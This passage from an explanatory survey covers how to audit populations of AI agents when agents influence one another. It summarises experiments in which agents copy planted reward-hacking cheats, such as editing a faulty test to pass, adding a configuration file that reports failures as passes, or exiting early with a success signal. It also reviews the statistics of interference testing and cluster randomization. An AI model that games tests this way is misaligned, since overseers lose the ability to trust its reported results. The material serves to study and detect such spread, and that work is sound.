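The real message raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and by 20.3 points compared with no message. But executors that received no message also completed far fewer permitted tasks, so they committed fewer violations partly because they did less of the work. In a separate set of tasks, the executor could not find the prerequisite without the coordinator's help, and the real message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%. Zhu constructed both sets of tasks to have these properties and warns that the results are not natural failure rates.

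The average effect also depends on which messages the coordinators wrote. In a follow-up with 959 messages, 219 recommended acting directly. Executors violated the policy after 218 of those, but only 21 times when neutral text replaced them. Another 713 messages recommended checking first. Executors never violated the policy after those, but did so 39 times when neutral text replaced them. If coordinators had recommended direct action twice as often, the average effect would have more than doubled, even with no change in how executors respond to each kind of advice.

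This also makes comparisons between models misleading. Coordinators running on Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended direct action in the follow-up, and their messages did not change the violation rate. That result does not show how a Sonnet 5 executor would respond to bad advice from another model. To find out, an auditor would have to give every executor the same messages.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, came closer to setting directly what each agent sees by using fixed texts. They gave twelve models the same purchasing task and environmental regulation, then added one signal at a time to the context, such as news that a peer agent had paid a fine or escaped an audit. Information about peers produced large compliance failures, as did pressure from managers and employees.

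### Vaid's experiments with planted cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used planted records on a much larger scale to study reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Of these, 16,129 ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Three experiments tested five other frontier models.

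The task came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails one test. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong value for that input. A detector flagged suspicious code, and language models that were not given the agent's condition checked every flagged submission and a tenth of the others.

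In the team conditions, each agent could also open a file with its teammates' earlier submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so the labels favoured cheating over correct work. In many experiments, Vaid planted a record containing code from an agent that had actually cheated, then changed one feature per condition. Most conditions had 84 agents.

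Vaid controlled the exposure in some comparisons but not in others:

| Comparison | Result | What determined the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cheat labelled "accepted" or "rejected" | Nearly every agent copied the accepted cheat, and most copied the rejected one | Vaid |
| Accepted cheat with or without a line reporting that an audit had reversed the decision | The line reduced copying | Vaid |
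| Honest agent's warning, with the cheat accepted or unlabelled | The warning worked before acceptance and largely failed after it | Vaid |
| New problem, after an accepted cheat or an empty record on the first one | 70% against 32% cheated | Vaid |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% of the agents who saw it cheated | Vaid supplied the cheat, but the reviewer chose the label |
| Agents in large networks with or without a cheating neighbour | 44% against 2% cheated | Mostly the earlier spread of cheating |

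Vaid also reports that 94% of teammates who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Seeing the cheat does not explain all of that rate, because 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they had an empty record but knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. If the two groups are comparable, seeing the cheat added about 61 percentage points.

The result for the AI reviewer is harder to interpret. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the workers who then saw a rejected cheat went on to cheat. That is almost the same as the 33% rate among workers with an empty record, so it does not by itself show that anyone copied. The experiment had no workers with both this reviewer and an empty record, so it cannot directly estimate how much seeing a rejected cheat raised the cheating rate.

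The experiments on warnings show why an auditor should change one thing at a time. An honest agent's note in the record did not reduce cheating, but a warning in the team chat did. The two experiments also differed in whether the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid then ran a third experiment that combined each warning condition (a note, a chat message or no warning) with a cheat that was either labelled as accepted or left unlabelled. The system's acceptance of the cheat mattered a great deal. A team that relies on honest agents to warn the others should therefore deliver the warning before the system accepts the work.

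Similarly, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two statements in the audit line: that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had received a penalty.

Exposure also affected later work. After the first problem, agents continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record. Vaid had chosen who saw the cheat on the first problem, so the difference between 70% and 32% is an effect of that choice. In another version, a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes before trying the second problem. An auditor who stops measuring after one task will miss this carryover.

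One frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the accepted cheat. With 84 agents in that condition, this result is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 3.5%. It also covers only this cheat and these instructions, and the same model might copy a different kind of cheat.

### Twelve networks of 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment put agents into networks of 256 positions, with one planted cheater in each network. Some networks were random. In others, each agent had six neighbours on a grid, and adjacent agents shared some neighbours. Vaid also controlled whether honest agents posted warnings or stayed silent.

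Vaid did not control which agents later acquired a cheating neighbour. Except for the planted cheater's own neighbours, whether an agent acquired one depended on which agents had already cheated. The difference between 44% and 2% therefore describes where cheating occurred, and part of it could have causes other than copying.

An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose two networks of equal size work on different problems and no agent influences any other. Half the agents cheat on the first problem and 1% cheat on the second. Each agent has six neighbours, so almost every agent in the first network has a cheating neighbour, but only 6% of those in the second do. Across both networks, 47% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures are close to Vaid's, even though no agent copied another.

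Copying is still probably the main explanation for Vaid's result, because the planted records show that the same model copies readily. But the size of the gap does not reliably estimate the effect of a cheating neighbour. Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbour had. Vaid ran a further experiment that tested whether large teams or teammates with failing code could explain this.

The comparisons between network types, and between warnings and silence, are experimental because Vaid set those conditions. However, each network counts as one observation, and there were only 12 networks, four per condition, with 191 live agents in each. Eight networks can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test comparing two conditions is 2/70, or about 0.03. The p-value can fall below 5% only if all four networks in one condition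 had more cheating than all four in the other. The experiment can therefore detect large and consistent differences but not moderate ones, even though these networks supplied 9,167 of the study's 20,111 agents.

### Why another study ranks the models differently

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also gave agents examples of cheating. They trained small open-weight models on programming tasks with a test program that was easy to fool, until the models learned to cheat. Other agents then saw three, five or ten of these models' passing solutions to different tasks before writing their own. The source models cheated mainly in one of two ways: one added a configuration file that makes the test program report failures as passes, and the other ended the test program early with a signal of success.

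The table shows how often six of the fourteen target models produced a confirmed cheat.

| Target model | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 5 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
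| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In this study, a Claude model copied most often with ten examples, and an OpenAI model almost never copied. Vaid's experiments found the reverse, with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna copying nearly every accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 copying none. The studies had no target model in common, so differences between model versions may explain some of the reversal.

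The exposures also differed. Vaid's agents saw a cheat for the problem they were working on, no correct solution could pass, and the instructions prohibited bypassing the tests. Hu and colleagues' agents saw cheats from other tasks, could pass by solving the problem, and had no such prohibition. Susceptibility also varied within this study. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but after a failure it received the test output and could try again for up to eight rounds. With the configuration-file source, it cheated on these retries in 14.5% of the initially failed tasks after seeing three examples and in 24.9% after seeing ten. An auditor should therefore measure susceptibility with the kinds of cheats, instructions and feedback that the deployed agents will encounter.

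### One source or several

Planted exposure can also separate the effect of the number of agents sending a message from the effect of the number of times others see it. A coordinated campaign by four agents usually produces more messages than one agent does, so an ordinary comparison mixes the two effects.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports a preregistered stress test in which either one source or four wrote the adversarial posts, with the number of exposures kept equal. Twelve honest agents discussed a policy question for six rounds. After the first round, each agent saw one adversarial post and four ordinary ones per round, for 60 adversarial exposures per trial.

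The researchers measured how far the honest agents moved towards the adversary's side on a scale from −3 to +3. With four core models, four sources moved them 0.057 further than one source, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.125. With three larger models, the difference was −0.040, with an interval from −0.113 to 0.035. Neither result shows a reliable advantage for several sources. The full experiment had 448 trials in 112 blocks. Each block had one trial per condition for the same model, topic and random seed, and the researchers compared blocks rather than individual posts.

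Holding exposure equal answers only part of the question about coordinated attacks, because real campaigns may gain much of their power by reaching more agents. The four sources also wrote different versions of the argument, so the treatment increased the variety of arguments as well as the number of sources. The honest agents wrote the ordinary posts, so the researchers fixed the number of those posts but not their content.

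### From one agent's response to a forecast of spread

To forecast whether a cheat will spread, the auditor multiplies the number of agents that read each cheat by the added probability that a reader copies it:

$$R = c \times \big[m(r_{\text{cheat}}) - m(r_{\text{clean}})\big]$$

In the example where the probability of cheating rises from 1% to 31%, the added probability is 0.30. If two agents read each submission, $R = 2 \times 0.30 = 0.6$. One cheat leads on average to 0.6 more, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of $1/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5$ including the first. In a population of 1,000 agents where ten cheat on their own initiative, the auditor should expect about 25 cheats.

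If five agents read each submission, $R$ is 1.5. One cheat then leads to 1.5 in the next round, 2.25 in the round after and about 58 in the tenth, unless new readers run out first. The agents respond to a cheat in the same way as before, but cheating now spreads instead of dying out.

The subtraction matters because some readers would have cheated anyway. With Vaid's rates of 94% and 33%, using 94% without subtracting 33% would make $R$ about 1.5 times its correct value.

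*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same product, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number. In the paper's tests, four model setups took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they had to continue another agent's harmful work. Wu and colleagues caution that such one-step results do not give the reproduction number, because they leave out how often agents pass work on and how soon an affected agent recovers. Both must be measured in a running population.

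The forecast also assumes that each cheat reaches new readers. On a grid like Vaid's, two adjacent agents have two neighbours in common. When an agent copies a cheat from its neighbour, at most three of its own six neighbours are new readers, because the other three are the original cheater and two agents that have already read the original. With an added probability of 0.30, the first cheat leads to $6 \times 0.30 = 1.8$ more, but each of those leads to at most $3 \times 0.30 = 0.9$ if seeing the cheat again has no further effect.

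An average response can hide differences between agents. Suppose half the agents have an added copying probability of 0.60 and the other half never copy. The average is still 0.30, so with two readers per cheat and thorough mixing, $R$ is 0.6. But if the susceptible agents read only one another's work, $R$ among them is 1.2 and the cheat spreads. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a matrix that records how readily each type of agent affects each other type.

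Agents may also respond differently to one cheat than to several. Agents with a copying threshold, like those in the forbidden-shortcut example, would give $R = 0$ in a test with one planted cheat. Vaid's experiment, which puts zero, one, two or three accepted cheaters in the record, has the right design for finding such thresholds.

Finally, a cheat may change as agents pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed ideas through chains of up to ten agents. The researchers wiped the agents' conversation memory between sessions. The paper gives the same rule in another form, that an idea tends to spread when agents meet more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the probability that each contact transmits it. Along the chains, some messages lost their original ideology but continued to spread just as well. A count of affected agents would not have shown this loss.

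### Comparing forecasts with what agents did

Hu and colleagues tested a version of this calculation. In their chains, each agent reads $k$ passing solutions from the previous agent, writes new ones, and hands on those that pass. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an attempt produces a cheat when one of the $k$ examples is a cheat, and $u_0$ the probability that an attempt passes when none is. If agents never cheat without an example and cheats are still rare, the share of cheats grows by this factor at each step:

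$$R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

$k/u_0$ is the average number of times the next agent's attempts use each passing solution, so $R$ is again readers per cheat times added probability. Difficult tasks are riskier because they produce fewer honest solutions, so each cheat is used more often. With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.06$, $R$ is 0.6 if half of the attempts pass but 1.5 if only a fifth do.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult tasks, the estimate was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with comments justifying it, and below 1 when it did not. The actual chains grew as justifications became more common and more persuasive. An auditor testing only the original, unexplained cheat would have forecast that it would die out.

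The researchers then mixed extra honest solutions into the shared pool. They calculated from the estimated responses that the cheat should stop growing when extra solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The cheat grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence for the formula, but it comes from three chains per condition with one model and one kind of cheat.

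The same theory gives a target for a verifier that reviews solutions before the next agent sees them. If the verifier accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and a share $a_N$ of other passing solutions, the factor becomes $R \times a_H/a_N$. To stop a cheat with $R = 3.40$ from growing, the verifier must accept cheats less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing solutions. A verifier that rejects 80% of both would slow the team down without reducing the share of cheats.

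Some forecasts need the whole response curve. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in a group and asked them to choose between two positions. They fitted the probability of choosing the first position with

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}$$

where $m$ runs from −1 if everyone else supports the second position to +1 if everyone supports the first. The parameter $\beta$ measures conformity and $h$ measures the model's own preference.

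Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first position 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided tends to end up supporting it. But if 95% of the group supports the second position, an agent chooses the first only 4% of the time, so the group can stay with the second position even though its members would not otherwise prefer it. Testing agents only in an evenly divided group would not reveal this outcome.

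De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted curves to predict which groups would stay in such a state, then tested the predictions on 20 randomly chosen pairs of opinions for each of nine models. The predicted boundary separated the groups that stayed from those that returned to their preferred position. Forecasting was easier because all agents in a group ran on the same model, saw everyone's opinion and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. In a deployed population with memory, private messages and several models, the auditor would have to plant many more kinds of records to measure the responses needed for such a forecast.

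## Testing whether an exposure mapping is right

An auditor who relies on a wrong exposure mapping can get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, so it would help to check the mapping against the experiment's own data. Under the simplest mapping, only an agent's own treatment affects its outcome, so testing that mapping means testing for interference. Statisticians have extended these tests to richer mappings.

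### A randomization test with pairs of agents

The usual tests build on Ronald Fisher's method for testing whether a treatment has any effect. The experimenter assumes that it has none, so each unit's outcome would have been the same under any assignment. The experimenter can then recompute the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated units for each assignment that could have occurred. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

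Testing for interference requires a different method, because an agent's own prompt may change its behaviour even when no agent influences another. The auditor therefore doesn't know what an agent with the prompt would have done without it. Peter Aronow's 2012 solution uses the outcomes of only some units, called focal units, and reshuffles the other units' treatments while keeping the focal units' treatments fixed (Alzubaidi and Higgins, 2024, *Detecting treatment interference under K-nearest-neighbors interference*). Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, extended the idea to a wider class of hypotheses.

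Suppose 12 agents work in six pairs, each with a writer and a reviewer. The auditor gives a new prompt to six randomly chosen agents and suspects that a reviewer with the prompt leads its writer to break more rules. The writers are the focal agents. The last column compares each writer with the average for writers that had the same treatment.

| Pair | Writer has the prompt | Reviewer has the prompt | Rules the writer broke | Difference from average |
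|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 9 | +2.33 |
| B | Yes | No | 5 | −1.67 |
| C | Yes | No | 6 | −0.67 |
| D | No | Yes | 7 | +2.67 |
| E | No | Yes | 4 | −0.33 |
| F | No | No | 2 | −2.33 |

The test then goes as follows:

1. Add up the last column for the writers whose reviewer has the prompt (A, D and E). The total is 4.67.
2. Keep the writers' treatments and results as they are, and list every way of giving the prompt to three of the six reviewers. There are 20, all equally likely.
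3. Compute the same total for each of the 20. If reviewers' prompts don't affect writers, the writers' results would have been the same every time.
4. Count the totals that are at least 4.67. Only the real assignment reaches it, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

A two-sided test would also count the assignment that gives −4.67, which raises the p-value to 0.10.

Without subtracting the averages, the p-value would be 0.20. Writers whose reviewers have the prompt broke 6.67 rules on average and the others broke 4.33, but four of the 20 assignments produce a raw difference at least that large. The writers' own prompts also affect their results, which adds noise to the raw comparison. Alzubaidi and Higgins found the same pattern in simulations with 256 units, each influenced by three others. At one level of interference, a raw comparison detected the interference 85% of the time when the units'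 own treatment had no effect, but 55% of the time when it had a large effect. The adjusted test detected it 84% of the time in both cases. When interference was very weak, no test detected it more than about 11% of the time.

The p-value is valid for any choice of focal agents that doesn't depend on the assignment or the results, but the choice affects the chance of detecting interference. A pair contributes to the test only if exactly one of its members is focal. In larger networks, Athey and colleagues recommend having many focal agents, many non-focal agents, and many links between the two groups. One of their methods picks an agent at random as focal, makes all its neighbours non-focal, and repeats this with the remaining agents until none are left.

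*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* points out that these tests detect only the influence of non-focal units on focal ones. In the example, the auditor would have to swap the roles to test whether writers affect reviewers. The test also misses influence that reaches every focal agent equally. If each agent with the prompt slows a queue that all 12 share, the delay is the same under all 20 assignments, because six agents have the prompt each time.

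Choosing focal agents without looking at the assignment can waste data. Suppose an auditor selects half of all two-agent teams and gives the prompt to one agent in each. To find spillover, the auditor compares the untreated agents in those teams with agents in the other teams. If the auditor picks one focal agent per team in advance, half of the focal agents in the selected teams will have the prompt and be useless for this comparison.

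Basse, Feller and Toulis (2017), in *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units*, prove that the experimenter may choose the focal agent from the untreated agents after seeing the assignment, as long as the calculation accounts for that choice. The test then only requires shuffling the labels "selected team" and "other team" among the focal agents. In a study of student absenteeism in Philadelphia, this test had about a third more power than earlier methods. Shuffling labels works for separate teams but not for networks in general. For networks, *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) provides an algorithm for choosing focal units and assignments.

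### Testing richer mappings

An auditor who already accepts that neighbours matter may want to know whether more distant agents matter too. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes how to test this with a third group, the buffer units, which are the neighbours of the focal units. The experimenter fixes the treatments of both the focal and buffer units. Only the treatments of more distant units vary, so a link between those treatments and the focal units' outcomes is evidence against the mapping.

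Athey and colleagues use the same approach to compare two definitions of the network, which would help an auditor with incomplete logs. To test whether chat links capture all the influence, the auditor fixes the treatments of the focal agents and their chat partners, then reshuffles the prompt among agents that share only files with them. Another version tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on which neighbours have the prompt or only on how many do.

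In *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*, Tiwari and Basu fit the outcomes to the proposed exposure, subtract the fitted effect, and check whether what remains is related to the neighbours' treatments. Their basic statistic can't detect influence from two or more links away, so an auditor has to choose a version for each distance. Huber and colleagues train a neural network to find a more complex exposure mapping, then test whether that mapping helps predict outcomes after accounting for the simple one.

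Failing to reject a mapping is weak evidence that it is right. Alzubaidi and Higgins applied five tests to 348 students from the school experiment on conflict, and the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Aronow and Samii had used the full data to estimate a spillover of about 15 percentage points. Alzubaidi and Higgins attribute the difference to their smaller sample and the tests' low power, and do not take their result as evidence against that estimate.

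### Tests that need no map of the network

An auditor may have no reliable list of who influences whom. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, run two experiments at once, assigning the treatment unit by unit in one part of the population and to whole clusters in the other. Without interference, both parts should give the same estimate on average.

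In the earlier example, each agent has six neighbours, the own effect is 0.10 and the whole-population effect is 0.40. Suppose the neighbours are teammates in teams of seven. Assigning the prompt agent by agent then gives an estimate of 0.10 on average, and assigning it team by team gives 0.40. The test divides the gap of 0.30 by its estimated standard deviation. If that is 0.08, the test statistic is 3.75, which is above the usual large-sample cutoff of 1.96 but below a more cautious cutoff of 4.47.

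In the simulations where the adjusted focal test succeeded 84% of the time, the comparison of designs succeeded 56% of the time with the usual cutoff and only 1% with the cautious one. The comparison also needs clusters that contain much of the influence between agents. If the auditor groups agents that never interact, both parts will give similar estimates, however strongly those agents affect others outside their cluster. The comparison also misses interference through a queue shared by the whole population, because the queue delays treated and untreated agents equally in both parts.

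Pouget-Abadie and colleagues tried their design on LinkedIn's experimentation platform in August 2016. Companies often give a new feature to a growing share of users, and *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) offers a test for such rollouts that also requires no prior knowledge of how the interference works.

Choi (2024), in *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments*, gives a way to estimate the minimum number of units affected by other units' treatments. The method works for yes-or-no outcomes and needs no assumption about the interference. Suppose that, in a population of 200 agents and after weighting by exposure probabilities, 30% of untreated agents break a rule when a neighbour has the prompt and 12% do when no neighbour has it. The difference is 18% of the population, or 36 agents. An agent unaffected by others adds nothing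 to this difference and an affected agent adds at most one, so at least 36 agents must be affected.

Because of sampling error, Choi reports a one-sided confidence interval for the lower bound. The true number of affected agents can be much higher, since agents that break more rules cancel out agents that break fewer. The method can therefore show that many agents are affected, but it can't show that only a few are.

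### Why no test can catch every violation

All these tests limit false alarms, but so would a test that never rejects any mapping. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models Based on Exposure Mappings* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any test can also reliably detect a wrong mapping.

They compare two nested models, where the richer one allows everything the simpler one does and more. For example, the simpler model might let only an agent's own treatment matter, and the richer one might add its neighbours' treatments. A Type I error is rejecting the simpler model when it is true, and a Type II error is keeping it when it is false. Gao and colleagues take the highest probability of each error over all the patterns of outcomes that the models allow, leaving out violations too small to matter. They prove that

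$$\text{worst-case Type I error} + \text{worst-case Type II error} \geq 1$$

for every test, every experimental design and every sample size. The result holds even for the largest violations possible when outcomes have to lie between −1 and 1. An auditor can achieve a total of exactly one without any data, by rejecting at random 5% of the time. The worst-case errors are then 5% and 95%.

The proof is short in the simplest case, where the treatment either does nothing or affects only the agent that receives it. Imagine two ways of making up a population:

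- In the first, a coin flip sets each agent's outcome to +1 or −1, and the treatment never changes it.
- In the second, a coin flip sets each agent's outcome without treatment, and treatment reverses it. Every agent responds as strongly as the limits allow.

The table shows four agents whose observed outcomes could have come from either population.

| Agent | Treated | Observed outcome | Outcome under the other treatment, first population | Outcome under the other treatment, second population |
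|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | No | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Yes | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | No | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last two columns are opposites, but the experimenter never sees them. Whatever the assignment, the observed outcomes in both populations are independent fair coin flips, so any test has the same average probability $r$ of rejecting "no effect" in either one. A test's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error, so its Type I error is at least $r$ and its Type II error is at least $1 - r$, which sum to at least one. Adding agents doesn't help because their outcomes are also coin flips, and a better design doesn't help because the argument holds for every assignment.

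The same construction can hide interference. For each agent and each value of its own treatment, a coin flip sets the agent's outcome when its partner is untreated, and treating the partner reverses that outcome. Every agent then reacts to its partner's treatment as strongly as possible, but the data look the same as they would without interference.

When their partner gets the prompt, about half of these agents move up and half move down, and nothing the auditor has recorded predicts which way an agent will move. The test with writers and reviewers can't detect this influence because it relies on influence going mostly in one direction.

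### A consistent test under a stronger assumption

Gao and colleagues show that a test can work if the auditor is willing to rule out some patterns in advance. They assume that each agent's outcome follows a straight line in the treated share of its neighbours, $T_i$:

$$y_i = \beta_{i,1} + \beta_{i,2}\,z_i + \beta_{i,3}\,T_i$$

This is a linear-in-means model. There is no interference if $\beta_{i,3}$ is zero for every agent. The test estimates the average of $\beta_{i,3}^2$, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel.

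To see why the straight line helps, suppose half the agents go from −1 to +1 as their neighbours get the prompt, and the other half go from +1 to −1. The average outcome is zero at every treated share. But when half of an agent's neighbours are treated, its outcome is zero, whichever type it is. When none or all are treated, its outcome is −1 or +1. The size of the outcomes therefore changes with the treated share even though their average does not. The estimator uses this by averaging weighted squared outcomes:

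$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,Y_i^2$$

The weight $W_i$ depends only on $T_i$ and the known distribution of $T_i$ under coin-flip assignment, and it makes the expected value of $W_i Y_i^2$ equal to $\beta_{i,3}^2$. An agent needs at least two neighbours, because with only one the treated share is always 0 or 1.

The test is consistent, meaning that both worst-case errors approach zero as the number of agents $n$ grows, if the largest number of neighbours $d_{\max}$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/5}$. A population with a single orchestrator linked to every worker does not meet this condition. The bound on the mean squared error is proportional to $d_{\max}^5/n$, so doubling $d_{\max}$ requires 32 times as many agents to keep the same bound.

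The test rejects "no interference" when $\hat{g}$ reaches $(d_{\max}^5/n)^{1/4}$. With six neighbours per agent, this cutoff is about 2.35 for 256 agents and 0.30 for a million, on a scale with a maximum of 4. In a population of a few hundred agents, the test would usually detect only extreme interference.

Safety audits face another obstacle because they often record only whether an agent broke a rule. Squaring an outcome that is always 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so if the probability of breaking the rule is linear in the treated share, $\hat{g}$ has an expected value of zero however steep the slope is. The auditor would need a graded outcome, such as a severity score.

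Gao and colleagues conclude that experimental data alone cannot validate an exposure mapping. They still see a use for tests if researchers state which violations prior knowledge rules out and choose tests aimed at the rest. For agents, that knowledge might come from permissions or the design of a shared tool. The theorem limits what an auditor can conclude when a test finds no violation, but it doesn't weaken a rejection by a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

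### Running the same population under several assignments

The theorem concerns fixed potential outcomes and one realized assignment, but an auditor of AI agents can often rerun the same population from a saved state under a different assignment. This seems to change the problem, though that is an inference from Gao and colleagues' proof, not one of their results.

An auditor can distinguish the two earlier populations of +1 and −1 outcomes with two runs, but not with one. The auditor runs the pairs once with no reviewers treated and once with all reviewers treated, keeping the writers' treatments fixed. Every writer's outcome changes between runs in the population with hidden interference, while none changes in the population without interference.

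Because real agents act partly at random, the auditor should run each assignment twice. Let $D_i$ be the difference in writer $i$'s outcome between the two assignments in the first pair of runs, and $D'_i$ the same difference in the second pair. If the randomness in the two pairs is independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i D'_i] = \big[y_i(z) - y_i(z')\big]^2$$

where $y_i$ is the probability that writer $i$ breaks the rule. Random variation cancels out on average, but real effects do not, even if they go in opposite directions.

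Suppose treating the reviewers raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50 for half of 100 writers and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20 for the other half. The average rate doesn't change, but the product averages 0.09. If the writers' random choices are independent, the standard error of that average is about 0.05 after one set of four runs and 0.016 after ten sets.

Rerunning also reveals influence that affects everyone equally. In the earlier example, 256 agents each have six neighbours and read a common notebook, through which the treated share of the population raises the probability of rule-breaking by up to 18 percentage points. Across runs, the auditor can choose ten agents with separate neighbourhoods, fix the treatments of those ten and their 60 neighbours, and treat either none or all of the other 186 agents. Treating all 186 rather than none raises the ten agents' probability of breaking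 the rule by about 13 percentage points through the notebook. If none of the 70 fixed agents is treated and the ten agents' outcomes are independent, about nine runs per condition would usually be enough to detect this increase.

The auditor should alternate the two assignments instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that a model update is not mistaken for interference. Comparing an assignment with itself is a useful check, because the product should then average zero.

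Even many reruns cover only a few of the possible assignments. If agents copy a shortcut only after five others use it, comparing runs where one agent uses it with runs where three do will miss the effect. The auditor still has to decide which assignments could matter, but can test a suspected violation directly without assuming that it affects all agents in the same way.

### Interaction without influence on Moltbook

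Agents that interact constantly may still have little effect on one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network where the users are AI agents. Between its launch and February 8, 2026, the agents wrote about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments.

Li and colleagues found what they call "interaction without influence". For each comment, they compared the agent's 20 posts before it with the 20 posts after it. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post the agent had commented on, and the changes in similarity looked much like those for random posts from the same day. Votes made no visible difference either, as an agent's next ten posts were no closer to its most popular recent posts than to its least popular ones.

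If influence on Moltbook is that weak, ignoring interference would do little harm when estimating effects on what agents post about. But nobody randomized what the agents read, and an agent could have been influenced by posts it never commented on, including some of the random posts used for comparison. The method also needs 40 posts from an agent in under two weeks, so it favours the most active agents, which Li and colleagues found changed least over time.

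The measurements cover the meaning and wording of posts, not actions such as running code or breaking a rule. During the same period, thousands of posts for minting memecoin-style tokens appeared on the site, which the researchers take as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is an incentive. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied planted cheats when the system had accepted them. The Moltbook result therefore doesn't rule out interference in another system, or on Moltbook for a different kind of behaviour.

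## Randomizing groups of agents

If an auditor flips a coin for each agent, almost every treated agent works among both treated and untreated peers. The auditor can avoid this by flipping one coin per group, so that either everyone in a group gets the intervention or nobody does. This is called cluster randomization, and each group is a cluster.

The method works best when agents influence only others in their own group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption partial interference, and vaccine researchers use it when an infection spreads within communities but not between them. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 100 teams of ten, and the teams don't influence each other. An agent in a treated team behaves as it would if all 1,000 agents were treated, and an agent in an untreated team behaves as it would if none were. The difference between the average for treated teams and the average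 for untreated teams estimates the effect of treating all the agents rather than none.

The auditor doesn't need an exposure mapping for interactions within a team, because the comparison between teams includes their effects, whether agents copy one another, compete for a queue or follow an influential leader.

### Forming groups from a network

Most agent populations don't divide into sealed teams. For these, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph cluster randomization*, proposed splitting the network into groups of closely linked units and flipping a coin for each group. Their algorithm, 3-net clustering, measures distance in hops, where one hop is one link:

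1. Pick any unmarked agent as a centre. Mark it and every agent within two hops of it.
2. Repeat with the remaining unmarked agents until none are left.
3. Assign each agent to the nearest centre, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

The centres are at least three hops apart, so each centre ends up in the same group as all its neighbours.

To estimate the whole-population effect, Ugander and colleagues compare fully treated agents (treated along with all their neighbours) with fully untreated ones. Let $c_i$ be the number of groups that contain agent $i$ or one of its neighbours. If each group is treated with probability $p$, agent $i$ is fully treated with probability $p^{c_i}$ and fully untreated with probability $(1-p)^{c_i}$. The estimator is

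$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\left[\frac{F_i^1}{p^{c_i}} - \frac{F_i^0}{(1-p)^{c_i}}\right]$$

where $F_i^1$ is 1 if the agent is fully treated and $F_i^0$ is 1 if it is fully untreated. These are the usual inverse-probability weights, but the exponent now counts groups instead of agents.

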